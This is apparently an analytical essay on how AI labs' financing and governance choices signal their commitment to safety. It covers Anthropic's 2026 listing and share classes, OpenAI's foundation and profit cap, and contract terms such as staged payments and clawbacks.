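SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, imposed stricter terms when it listed in June 2026. No existing shareholder sold in that offering, and Elon Musk had to hold his stake for 366 days with no early release, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026). This comparison suggests that lock-ups are not good evidence of safety work, since they would imply that xAI was more careful than Anthropic. A simpler explanation is that both companies wanted to limit how many shares reached the market at once. The same article reports that Anthropic considered longer lock-ups to limit swings in its share price.

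Anthropic's other employees have more freedom to sell their shares. They could sell 10% on the first day, which worried investors mainly because it would add to the supply. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026) quotes Chris Beauchamp of the broker IG, who feared "a major wave of shares hitting the market". Employees can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains that from then on, most of them will have to set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making such a plan and selling, and Anthropic makes many employees wait 60.

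This rule could help safety somewhat. A researcher who discovers that a model is dangerous can't sell her shares before the news gets out, unless she already has a sale scheduled. An adviser to Anthropic employees also thought the rule would make it easier for executives to discuss sensitive matters with staff. But companies usually adopt such plans to protect themselves and their employees from accusations of insider trading, and a careless lab needs that protection at least as much as a careful one.

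Protos reports that Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense in the third quarter of 2026 to match shares that its staff had donated to charity. An employee who gives away half her shares has less to lose from an accident, so by Jensen and Meckling's reasoning she should care less about preventing one. But someone who gives away a fortune probably cares more than most people about strangers, who would suffer much of the harm. Investors shouldn't conclude too much from the donations, because tax relief and the company's matching gift both make them cheaper. Still, employees who wanted only to get rich would be unlikely to donate on this scale.

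Even a long lock-up achieves little if the holder can pass the risk to someone else, for instance by borrowing against the shares and leaving the lender to take the loss. Anthropic's banks seem to have thought of this, at least for Amazon. According to Protos' *Amazon cash burn accelerates as it waits to sell Anthropic shares* (2026), Amazon can't lend out its Anthropic shares during the lock-up, and any lender that takes them as security is bound by the same restrictions. Terms like these would matter more for the founders, since Amazon doesn't run Anthropic's safety work.

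### Borrowing and the temptation to gamble

Borrowing gives a lab's insiders different reasons to be careful than selling shares does. Suppose that after raising money, the insiders choose between two plans. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of yielding 100 and otherwise yields nothing, so it is worth 90 on average. The fast plan has a 40% chance of yielding 200 and otherwise yields nothing, so it is worth 80 on average. Investors can't see which plan the insiders choose. The table shows the insiders' expected payoffs under three kinds of financing.

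| Financing | Cautious plan | Fast plan | Insiders choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt of 60 | 0.9 × 40 = 36 | 0.4 × 140 = 56 | Fast |
| Investors own half the shares | 0.9 × 50 = 45 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | Cautious |
| Investors own half the shares, and total payouts can't exceed 100 | 0.9 × 50 = 45 | 0.4 × 50 = 20 | Cautious |

With debt, the insiders keep everything above 60 if the plan succeeds, while the lenders bear most of the loss if it fails. This tempts the insiders to choose the riskier plan, as Jensen and Meckling also describe. Lenders who foresee this expect to get back only 0.4 × 60 = 24, so they will lend only 24 in return for a promise of 60. With shares, both sides gain and lose in proportion, so the insiders choose the plan that is worth more overall.

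Stephen Ross, in *The Determination of Financial Structure* (1977), explains how debt could be good news. In his model, managers know whether their company is good or bad, and are personally penalized if it goes bankrupt. A good company can carry more debt before bankruptcy becomes likely, so its managers borrow more, and investors take heavy borrowing as a sign of quality. The managers of a bad company could borrow as much, but don't because they would face the penalty too often.

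The penalty has to be large to outweigh the insiders' higher expected gain from the fast plan in the table. Suppose they lose an extra P if the company fails. The chance of failure is 0.1 under the cautious plan and 0.6 under the fast one, so they choose caution if 36 − 0.1P is more than 56 − 0.6P. P must therefore be above 40, which is more than the 36 they expect to make from the cautious plan. Bankruptcy would embarrass founders who have already sold hundreds of millions of dollars of shares, but it probably wouldn't ruin them. Without other evidence, investors should treat heavy borrowing by a frontier lab as a reason to worry.

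### Anthropic's convertible notes

Anthropic's borrowing from its big partners has turned out much more like a sale of shares. A convertible note lets the lender swap the debt for shares, which reduces the insiders' reward for gambling. In the example, if the lenders can swap their debt of 60 for a fixed fraction of the company, they will do so when the fast plan succeeds, and the insiders must share the 200. If the fraction is above 55%, the insiders expect less than 36 from the fast plan and prefer the cautious one. If it is smaller, they still prefer the fast plan.

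Anthropic's share price has risen so much that its notes are worth far more as shares than as debt. CNA's *Anthropic logged net loss of over $80 billion in first half* (2026) reports that the company had to record a $72 billion charge in the first half of 2026 because the notes had risen in value. The notes count as a liability, so the increase appears as a loss even though no cash left the company. Thezvi suggests that investors should think of the notes as already converted. Noteholders gain from further success much as shareholders do, and they would become ordinary lenders again only if the company's value collapsed.

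The notes therefore don't tempt the insiders to gamble the way ordinary debt would. But there's little reason to think Anthropic chose them for that purpose. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Amazon would own about 23.8% of Anthropic if it converted everything, but that it kept to an agreed ownership limit and held 14.7% after the listing. The notes let Amazon benefit from more of Anthropic's growth without a larger shareholding. Notes can also spare both sides an argument about what a fast-growing company is worth, and a careless lab would have had the same reasons to issue them.

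One part of Amazon's financing may even work against safety. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* describes an agreement to provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion portions, as Anthropic reaches set amounts of computing capacity. Anthropic gets this money by building capacity faster, whether or not its safety work keeps up.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI once used an arrangement like the one in the third row of the table. When it first took money from profit-seeking investors in 2019, it capped the earliest investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit that controlled it. A cap can serve as a signal because it affects cautious and fast labs differently. In the example, a cap of 100 costs the insiders of a fast lab 20 but costs those of a cautious lab nothing, since the cautious plan never yields more than 100.

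A profit cap works as a signal only if it is low enough to matter. A cap of 200 in the example would cost neither lab anything. Under OpenAI's cap, an investor who had put in $10 million could still have taken out $1 billion, which would satisfy most people who invest in start-ups. But OpenAI was trying to build artificial general intelligence, which it thought might be worth far more. Insiders who believed this and meant to build it first at any risk would have given up a lot by accepting the cap. How much the cap revealed in 2019 therefore depended on how likely OpenAI thought it was that returns would exceed the cap.

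Gad Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, doubts that caps help at all. In an article for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, he argues that profit-seeking owners support safety mainly because it may raise the value of their shares, for example by avoiding lawsuits. A cap on their gains gives them less reason to accept lower profits now for a safer company later. He is right about safety work that makes an already successful company more valuable, because a capped owner gets none of the extra value. But the work in the example lab prevents a total loss, so an owner whose payout is capped at 100 still gains 20 on average when the chance of getting it rises from 70% to 90%.

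Weiss also points out that a cap doesn't limit the other ways a technology company earns money from its investment. A partner that sells a lab computing power profits from the lab's growth even if its shares pay nothing more. Employees whose gains are capped may also leave for a lab that offers unlimited gains. He suggests that such arrangements may work better as public relations than as a way to enforce a commitment to safety.

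OpenAI dropped the cap when it reorganised in October 2025 and gave its investors ordinary shares. In the example, removing the cap is worth nothing to a cautious lab and 20 to a fast one, so an investor might take the removal as a sign that OpenAI intended to go fast. But OpenAI also needed far more money than it had in 2019, and SoftBank had made part of its investment conditional on the reorganisation. A cautious lab that needed the same money might have done the same. Investors can therefore learn more from the removal about caps than about OpenAI's character. A lab can give up a cap when new investors object to it, and a fast-growing lab will need those investors most.

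### When a lab chooses to raise money

*Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have* (1984), by Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf, gives investors a reason to be suspicious of any company that sells new shares. In its model, managers act for the existing shareholders and know more than the market does, so they are most eager to sell shares when the price is too high.

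Suppose a lab could spend 40 on a project worth 43. Without the project, half of all labs are careful and worth 90, and the rest are careless and worth 70. Investors can't tell them apart, so they value any lab with the project at the average of 80 plus 43, or 123, and want 32.5% of it for their 40. The existing owners of a careful lab would keep 67.5% of 133, slightly less than the 90 they already have, so they turn the project down even though it is worth more than it costs. The owners of a careless lab would keep 67.5% of 113, or about 76, which is more than the 70 they already have, so they go ahead. Investors learn that only careless labs sell shares, so they pay less for the shares.

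Myers and Majluf conclude that companies should use their own cash first, then borrow if they can do so safely, because the value of safe debt hardly depends on what the managers know. But borrowing doesn't help the example lab. An accident leaves it worth nothing, so lenders lose everything whenever shareholders do, and a careful lab gets too little for either its debt or its shares.

Anthropic sold shares even though it still had most of the money from its earlier rounds. An investor who followed Myers and Majluf might suspect that the insiders thought the price too high. But Anthropic also had large bills to pay. The Tech Portal reports that $69.8 billion for purchases and leases is due within twelve months, and much more after that. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that Matt Kennedy of Renaissance Capital, which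 studies new listings, thought the company might have got a higher valuation by waiting a year. Buyers don't seem to have been very suspicious either, since they ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*.

Anthropic's cash and the proceeds of the listing total about three and a half times the payments due in the first year, so it could probably afford to hold back a model for several months. But a careless lab would also want the money, and might spend it on training the next model sooner. Investors can therefore infer that Anthropic could afford a delay, but not that it would choose one.

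OpenAI, by contrast, decided not to go public in 2026 and gave safety as the reason. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported in September that Altman considered 2026 an "ill-advised moment" for a listing because the company had so much safety and alignment work to do. Later that month, he said that OpenAI wouldn't hurry to list until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026).

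Staying private could in principle protect safety work, because a listed company has to report its results every quarter and its share price falls if they disappoint. But OpenAI already had other reasons to wait. In June it said that some things it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company. According to Business Today's *2026 public debut* (2026), the New York Times reported that month that OpenAI was considering waiting until 2027. SpaceX's shares had dropped sharply at the time. In August OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that it would be a public company in 2027, or sooner if business picked up, and that the money it had raised in March gave it flexibility. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) quotes both statements.

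OpenAI already expected to list in 2027 when Altman mentioned safety, so concern for safety can explain at most why he ruled out an earlier date. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives another motive, which is that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic.

Delaying its listing may have cost OpenAI money. Marketplace puts the company's 2025 loss at $39 billion, so it needs new funding regularly, and its private fundraising in the autumn fell short of the original target. But a lab that was careless about safety and nervous about the market would have accepted the same cost. Investors also learn less about a private company, since it doesn't have to publish a prospectus or regular accounts. If OpenAI did delay its listing for safety reasons, it also delayed some of the disclosures that might have helped investors verify this.

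Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development on the day that Altman's interview appeared, and the company listed its shares about ten weeks later. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they care about safety, but they made opposite financing choices. Each had good commercial reasons, so investors can infer little from either choice about the lab's commitment to safety.

### Labs with nothing to sell

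A few labs have raised money while promising not to sell anything for years. The best known is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded with two others in 2024. It raised $1 billion that year and reportedly another $2 billion in 2025. Its founders said its first product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, and that the company would do nothing else until then.

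A promise to sell nothing might cost a careless lab more than a careful one, because the careless lab could start selling sooner. Suppose a careful lab would need two years of testing before its first release and would then earn 6, while a careless lab would release at once and earn 12. If investors reward the promise with something worth between 6 and 12, only the careful lab gains by making it.

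However, a lab that couldn't build a competitive product would give up nothing by making the promise, so it would be the most eager of the three to make it. Investors have to judge from the founders' record whether the lab could have sold something. Sutskever's record is outstanding, so he probably gave up real revenue. It is less clear that he did so for safety, since a researcher might also want to avoid the distraction of customers.

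A lab without customers faces less pressure to release a model early, but its investors can't see how its models behave in ordinary use or learn from small accidents before larger ones happen. The lab can also change its plans. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that his company might release something earlier than planned, partly because people would benefit from seeing powerful AI in use. That may well be a good reason, but investors who had relied on the original promise had no way to hold him to it.

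## Contract terms and control rights as signals

Sutskever's investors could have held him to his original plan if he had put it in a contract. A contract can set penalties for a broken promise and specify who runs the lab in a dispute. A lab that accepts such terms may give investors some evidence about safety work they can't see.

### What makes a term informative

The insiders of the example lab keep 30% of the shares, so the safety work earns them 6 and costs them 8. They will do it only if skipping it costs them at least another 2. Suppose they agree to personally pay 10 if an arbitrator finds that they skipped the work. If the arbitrator catches 50% of careless labs and wrongly rules against 10% of careful ones, the term costs a careless lab's insiders 5 on average and a careful lab's insiders 1. The difference of 4 is more than the 2 needed, so the insiders do the work. But if the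 arbitrator catches only 30% of careless labs and wrongly rules against 15% of careful ones, the difference is 1.5, and the insiders skip the work even though the penalty is still 10.

A contract term works only if a court or some other third party can tell fairly reliably whether the lab kept its promise. This is hard to arrange for safety, because promises that are easy to verify tend to be about things investors don't much care about. A judge would struggle to decide whether a lab had "invested adequately" in safety. She could check that it had spent a tenth of its compute on projects labelled as safety, but a careless lab could meet that target by relabelling other projects.

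The term must also be expensive for the lab to escape. If the insiders can buy a waiver for 1 once the money has arrived, the term never costs a careless lab more than 1. OpenAI's profit cap was also a written term, but the company dropped it when it needed investors who disliked it.

### Who should be in charge, and when

Some decisions are too unpredictable to write into a contract, so the contract names who will make them. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton studied how to assign this control in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992). In their model, a founder without money of her own needs an investor. The investor cares only about returns, while the founder also cares about things other than money, such as her reputation or the project itself.

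Suppose a lab's new model turns out to have a serious fault. The company will be worth 60 if it withdraws the model and 50 if it doesn't, but the founders would give 5 to avoid the embarrassment of a withdrawal. With 30% of the shares, the founders get 18 if they withdraw the model and 15 + 5 = 20 if they keep it in use, so they keep it in use, and the investors lose 7. The investors could pay the founders to withdraw the model, but investors who expect to have to do this may not invest.

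Investors with control would withdraw the model at once. In good times, though, they might sell the whole company for a slightly better return, even if the founders valued the project far more than the difference but couldn't afford to pay them not to sell. Aghion and Bolton show that it can be best to let the founders run the company while things go well and to give investors control after a bad result that a court can verify. Ordinary debt works roughly like this, since a lender can take over when the borrower defaults.

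Venture capitalists write contracts of this kind. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003), examined 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 companies. The venture capitalists had a board majority in 25% of cases and the founders in 14%. In the other 61% neither side did, so outside directors could decide a dispute. Many contracts shifted control according to financial results, such as a minimum profit, or non-financial ones, such as a regulator's approval of a new drug. Investors typically took full control of a company that did badly. If it did very well, they kept their claim on the profits but gave up most of their control.

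A lab's contract could use a safety result in the same way, for example by giving investors more board seats if an AI model failed an outside test. But Aghion and Bolton's model has only two parties, and an AI accident may hurt many others. If the company were better off keeping the faulty AI model on the market, and most of the harm fell on third parties, founders and investors would both want to keep selling it. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given power to a body that is meant to consider the interests of those third parties.

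### Anthropic's five classes of shares

The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 divides votes and profits among five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
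| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Other employees | Certain limited matters only | No |

The trust chooses four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Shareholders elect the other three, but the founders' single share outvotes everyone else's, so the founders in effect choose them. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it could replace its four directors with people who would.

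The founders own much less of Anthropic than they control. Financial Express lists holdings that add up to about 1.7 billion shares, or roughly 9% of the company, counting shares it may still have to issue. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them can cast 50.1% of the company's votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. If the founders can't agree, the Class F votes are cast in the same proportions as everyone else's.

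The founder share has no expiry date. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that it lapses only after the founders' holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row. After a 450-day transition, Anthropic then cancels the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them. From then on, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This would slow down any attempt to take over the board. In the contracts that Kaplan and Strömberg studied, control often moved when the company did badly, whereas at Anthropic it moves when founders leave, and an accident would not trigger any change.

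The first draft of Anthropic's prospectus had no founder share. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts and found that the company added it later, and that the trust alone had held control until then. The addition protects the founders against future shareholders, but the trust now shares power with the people it is supposed to watch.

The trust was also slow to use its own power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, calculated from Anthropic's charter and fundraising that the trust would gain the right to choose a majority of directors no later than 2025. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that Anthropic did not announce a trust-appointed majority until April 2026, when the trust chose Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. An investor who had relied on the charter alone would have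 overestimated how active the trust was.

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 after long talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Its business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it. The foundation alone appoints and can remove OpenAI Group's directors, so investors have no more say in choosing the board than Anthropic's public shareholders do.

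The foundation also oversees a Safety and Security Committee, which can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. When the company reorganised, the committee's chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Under the agreement, he sits on the foundation's board but only observes meetings of the company's board. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On paper, the power to stop a release is stronger than anything in the public description of Anthropic's trust, because it covers a specific decision and belongs to a named committee.

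Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, whereas most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. A 26% stake in the example lab would gain 5.2 from the safety work, so the foundation has a good financial reason to prevent accidents that would ruin the company. It has no such reason to prevent harm that falls only on outsiders, and it loses money whenever its committee delays a profitable model. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so the same people are often responsible for both the foundation and the company.

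Investors should be careful about what they infer from these terms, because OpenAI agreed to them when it needed the attorneys general not to block its reorganisation. A careless lab in the same position would have agreed to much the same conditions. The terms may still make OpenAI behave more carefully, since public officials can enforce them. OpenAI would also find it hard to undo them without those officials' consent, though that protection may not be enough. A critic interviewed by Fortune (2026) said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the agreement, should its structure get in the way of a listing at a reasonable price.

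### What public benefit status adds

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires directors of such companies to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

A shareholder who thinks the directors have failed to balance these interests can sue. In a listed company, owning $2 million worth of shares is enough to do so. Members of the public can't sue. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter also explains that courts won't second-guess a decision the directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. A board that chose speed over safety after a proper discussion would almost certainly win.

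Public benefit corporation status may matter more as protection for directors who choose safety. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, thinks directors hardly need this protection. Those at an ordinary company can already justify safety work as good for shareholders in the long run, and investors in start-ups rarely sue, because it would damage their reputation. The point about reputation has less force now that Anthropic has public shareholders. Still, a careless lab gives up very little by adopting the status, because Delaware has let companies drop it by an ordinary majority vote since 2020, unless their charters require more.

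### The case against trusts and foundations

Formal control may mean little when a lab depends on others for what it needs to survive. Weiss argues that even trustees who want only what is best for society may give in to investors or suppliers if the company would otherwise fail.

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter develops this into a theory of how labs lose their original purpose. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had used the term "amoral drift" for how a listed company's social commitments erode. A buyer who plans to abandon the commitments can offer shareholders a better price. Each shareholder accepts because she knows her own vote won't decide the outcome. Managers who want to keep their jobs therefore abandon the commitments before a buyer can.

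AI labs built defences against shareholders, but the chapter argues that employees and big suppliers who own shares are the greater threat. It calls them "superstakeholders" because they have as much to gain from growth as any investor and can also cripple the company by leaving. OpenAI's board had the formal right to dismiss Altman, but it had to back down. After the dismissal, outside investors were backing out of a planned purchase of employees' shares and considering valuing OpenAI at zero. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

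Anthropic's partners have similar leverage. International Business Times Australia reports that cloud marketplaces run by companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A partner in that position doesn't need votes to influence the company, so it is not very reassuring that most of the partners' shares are non-voting.

Other critics doubt the trust itself. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule it if employees side with them. He also thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance in general, not for AI safety. Fortune reported in June 2026, before the listing, that a supermajority of investors could abolish the trust. It is also unclear who would sue the trustees if they neglected safety. According to Anthropic's lawyers, the company and certain large shareholders can sue to enforce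 the trust's terms. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter notes that shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but presumably not trustees who allowed something dangerous and profitable.

### The case for them

Anthropic's defenders can reply that nobody has yet designed anything better. The academic paper that Fortune describes criticizes both labs but prefers Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's. Staggered terms and a founder share also protect against the kind of takeover that worried Hart and Zingales. Seven founders with one vote each are harder to corrupt or replace than a single dominant chief executive such as Musk.

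Weiss's own argument also helps justify giving the founders so much power. He points out that unsafe decisions can come from ignorance as well as greed, and that outside trustees usually know less than the people who built the technology. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They may be good at asking whether somebody has tested a dangerous product properly, but they will depend on the founders for most of what they know about the product. A founder who understands the danger and has the votes to act on it could respond faster than a committee.

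Anthropic also warned investors that its structure might cost them money. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a warning that its decisions may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Companies include such warnings partly to avoid lawsuits, but this one makes it harder for shareholders to complain later that a delay for safety surprised them.

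### Freedom to spend on safety

These arrangements can show only that a lab is free to spend on safety. If the insiders of the example lab held 50.1% of the votes but kept their stake at 30%, nobody could stop them from doing the safety work. They would skip it anyway, because it would still cost them more than they would gain. Their votes matter only if they want to do the work and investors would otherwise prevent it.

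Careless founders like control too, because it secures their jobs and lets them ignore investors who complain about waste. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls the company's votes, and The Straits Times reports that Meta pushed back for years against shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle the matter. In that case the investors asked for more caution, and founder control kept them from getting it.

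A founder share could still be a signal if it lowered the company's stock price, since careful founders might be more willing to accept a lower price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status might lead some investors to pay less. Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026), which sells research to investors, gave Anthropic's governance 8.0 but said the score could end up between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. The shares sold for more than the advertised range. They might have sold for even more without the founder share, but any discount was too small to notice, and careless founders would have accepted it too.

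The trust may be more informative, because careless founders are more likely to lose control under it. Suppose the founders of the example lab value staying in charge at 20, and trustees would remove them 20% of the time if they skip the safety work and 2% of the time if they do it. Their expected loss is then 4 if they skip the work and 0.4 if they do it. The difference of 3.6 exceeds the missing 2, so the founders do the work. If the trustees find out only half as often, the difference falls to 1.6 and the founders skip it. If the founders can overrule the trustees, the difference is zero and they skip it too.

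An investor should therefore ask what the trustees can find out and whether they could win a dispute. Nobody has seen Anthropic's trust remove a director against the founders' wishes, so there is no direct evidence on either question. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The share structure makes it easier for him to keep that promise under pressure from shareholders, but it doesn't oblige him to keep it.

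### Paying in stages

Investors without votes can still make part of their payment depend on safety work. Suppose they agree to pay 63 for 70% of the example lab but hold back 20 until the lab passes an outside examination of its safety work. The examiner passes 95% of careful labs and 60% of careless ones, so a careful lab expects to lose 1 and a careless lab 8. The difference of 7 is far more than the insiders need to make the work worthwhile, and holding back 6 would be enough. Even a fairly poor examination can give a lab sufficient reason to do the work if a large enough payment depends on the result.

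The investors can't be the examiners, though, because they would save 20 by announcing that the lab had failed. They might also threaten to fail it unless it agreed to something else they want, such as an earlier release. And a lab that needed the second payment for compute could collapse because of an examiner's mistake.

Labs receive money in stages, but the published conditions concern growth rather than safety, as with Amazon's commitments to OpenAI and Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts Amazon's total commitment to Anthropic at up to $33 billion, part of it staged. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as each gigawatt of data centres came into use, but it later replaced that plan.

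No published account of a major AI financing describes a payment that depends on safety work, an interest rate that rises when a lab misses a safety target, a right to reclaim money after an accident, or a safety covenant (a promise in a loan or investment contract that gives the investor certain rights if the lab breaks it). Private contracts may contain such terms, but a lab that had agreed to one would have a strong reason to tell other investors about it.

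Difficulty finding a neutral judge doesn't fully explain why such terms are absent. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to confirm any OpenAI claim to have reached artificial general intelligence, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on it. Whether a lab has reached artificial general intelligence is at least as hard to judge as whether it completed a list of safety tests. Investors apparently pay for expert judgement when they think enough money depends on the answer.

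### Taking money back

A clawback lets a company or its investors recover money they have already paid. The insiders could keep the cash from selling their shares and promise to return 12 if there is an accident, instead of handing over the deposit of 12 described earlier. The incentive is the same, and they don't need spare money at the start. However, someone has to collect the money years later from people who may have spent it, given it away or moved it out of reach.

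Companies listed in the United States must already reclaim some executive pay if they have to correct their accounts. This rule now covers Anthropic, but it applies to false figures, not unsafe models. Banks have gone further. Wells Fargo cancelled or reclaimed more than $130 million from two executives after its staff opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Much of that was in shares and options the executives had not yet received, which are far easier to take away than cash.

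The *Harvard Law Review* chapter proposes something similar for AI labs. Employees would receive more shares after three years if the lab met its safety goals, and fewer if it had accidents. The chapter identifies two weaknesses in its proposal. Whoever measures safety would have great power over everyone's pay, so the chapter suggests leaving the measurement to an outside body such as Anthropic's trust. Some dangers may also appear long after the three years, but few people would join a lab that made them wait much longer for their shares.

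The chapter also discusses two unusual kinds of loan designed by other scholars. With a corporate social responsibility bond, the borrower doesn't have to repay the money if it meets its social goals. With "flexible low yield paper", the lender accepts low interest but receives shares if the founders abandon their mission, diluting the other shareholders. Either loan would give employees and shareholders a reason not to press the lab to abandon its goals. Both would also cost a careful lab much less than a careless one, as a good signal must. The obstacle is finding lenders, because they would have to give up a normal return, and labs now need more money than such lenders are likely to have.

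### What happened when lenders tried this for the environment

Banks and companies have tested a milder version on a large scale. The interest rate on a sustainability-linked loan goes up or down depending on whether the borrower meets targets such as lower carbon emissions. Philips took out one of the first in 2017, a €1 billion credit line whose rate depended on an outside firm's rating of the company's sustainability. By 2021 companies were signing several hundred billion dollars' worth of these loans a year.

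Research on sustainability-linked loans has been discouraging. *ESG Lending*, by Sehoon Kim and colleagues, found that many borrowers disclosed little about their targets, and that these borrowers' environmental and social ratings tended to get worse after the loan. *Who Benefits from Sustainability-Linked Loans?*, by Kai Du, Jarrad Harford and David Shin, found no significant improvement among borrowers, and no clear sign that they paid less interest to begin with. The banks did seem to benefit, by attracting more deposits. Environmental and social ratings are a rough measure of what companies do, so the studies may have missed some effects, though probably not a large one.

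Small penalties are one likely reason. Many of these loans change the interest rate by only about 0.05 percentage points. Sustainability-linked bonds, which work in the same way, often change it by 0.25 points. *Who Pays for Sustainability?*, by Julian Kölbel and Adrien-Paul Lambillon, found that issuers of such bonds could save more from a lower starting rate than they stood to lose by missing the target. A company could therefore benefit from issuing one even if it had no intention of meeting its target.

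Suppose the example lab borrows 10 on these terms. Its shareholders now receive 90 if there is no accident, so the safety work raises the value of the insiders' 30% stake by 0.3 × 0.2 × 90 = 5.4, which is 2.6 less than the work costs them. The penalty, a rise of 0.25 percentage points in the interest rate, costs the company 0.025 a year, and the insiders' share of that is 0.0075. The penalty would have to be more than 300 times as large for the insiders to gain from doing the safety work.

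Lenders do enforce these terms. When the Italian energy company Enel missed a 2023 emissions target, the interest rate on about €10 billion of its bonds rose by 0.25 percentage points. This cost Enel roughly €25 million a year, against profits of several billion. Enel blamed the Italian government, which had told power stations to burn more coal during the gas shortage that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A lab that missed a safety target could blame something outside its control too, so the contract would have to state in advance whether that mattered. There is also no measure of an AI model's safety as widely accepted as the one Enel's lenders used for carbon emissions.

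### Commitment that investors can't see

Some labs may have more to lose by breaking a promise than investors realise. For example, the founders might have privately told staff that they would resign rather than break it. In *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, Li (2026) asks whether someone who would lose by breaking a contract can benefit from this when the other side can't see it. The paper is about borrowers and government buyers, so it applies to AI labs only by analogy.

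In Li's main example, a company borrows an amount *i*, earns 2*i* with it and promises to repay it at an interest rate *r*. If the company doesn't repay, a court gives its assets to the investor. The investor finds each extra dollar harder to spare, and if she trusts the company she lends *i* = *r*. The company then owes *r*(1 + *r*) and will repay only if its assets are worth at least that much, since otherwise it is cheaper to lose them.

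A company with assets of 0.24 can credibly promise 20% interest. It borrows 0.2, turns it into 0.4 and repays 0.24, for a gain of 0.16. A company with assets of 0.75 can credibly promise 50%. It borrows 0.5, turns it into 1 and repays 0.75, for a gain of 0.25. But if investors can't see the assets, the weaker company can also promise 50%. It would borrow 0.5, turn it into 1, refuse to repay and lose its assets of 0.24, for a gain of 0.76. Investors therefore can't trust the higher offer.

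Li shows that investors can't keep lending on compromise terms that suit an average company. If strong companies would repay at some interest rate and weak ones wouldn't, a strong company could offer slightly less interest. A weak company would lose by making the same offer, because it wouldn't pay the interest anyway and even a trusting investor would lend it less than before. Investors should therefore conclude that the offer comes from a company that means to repay, so strong companies abandon the compromise. In the end, every company gets the terms that the weakest one could honour. In the example, they all end up with 0.16, even if nearly all of them are strong.

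For a lab, this would mean that investors don't offer better terms in return for private resolve, however real it is. Disclosure helps only when it rules out the worst case. Li applies this to credit ratings and finds that each borrower gets the terms that suit the weakest borrower with the same grade. A trust whose powers investors can't fully assess would do little for a lab's terms, because investors would assume that the founders can overrule it. A published charter that clearly prevented the founders from doing so could do more. So could a law that set a minimum penalty for any lab that broke its promises, because it would improve the terms even for labs that never meant to break them.

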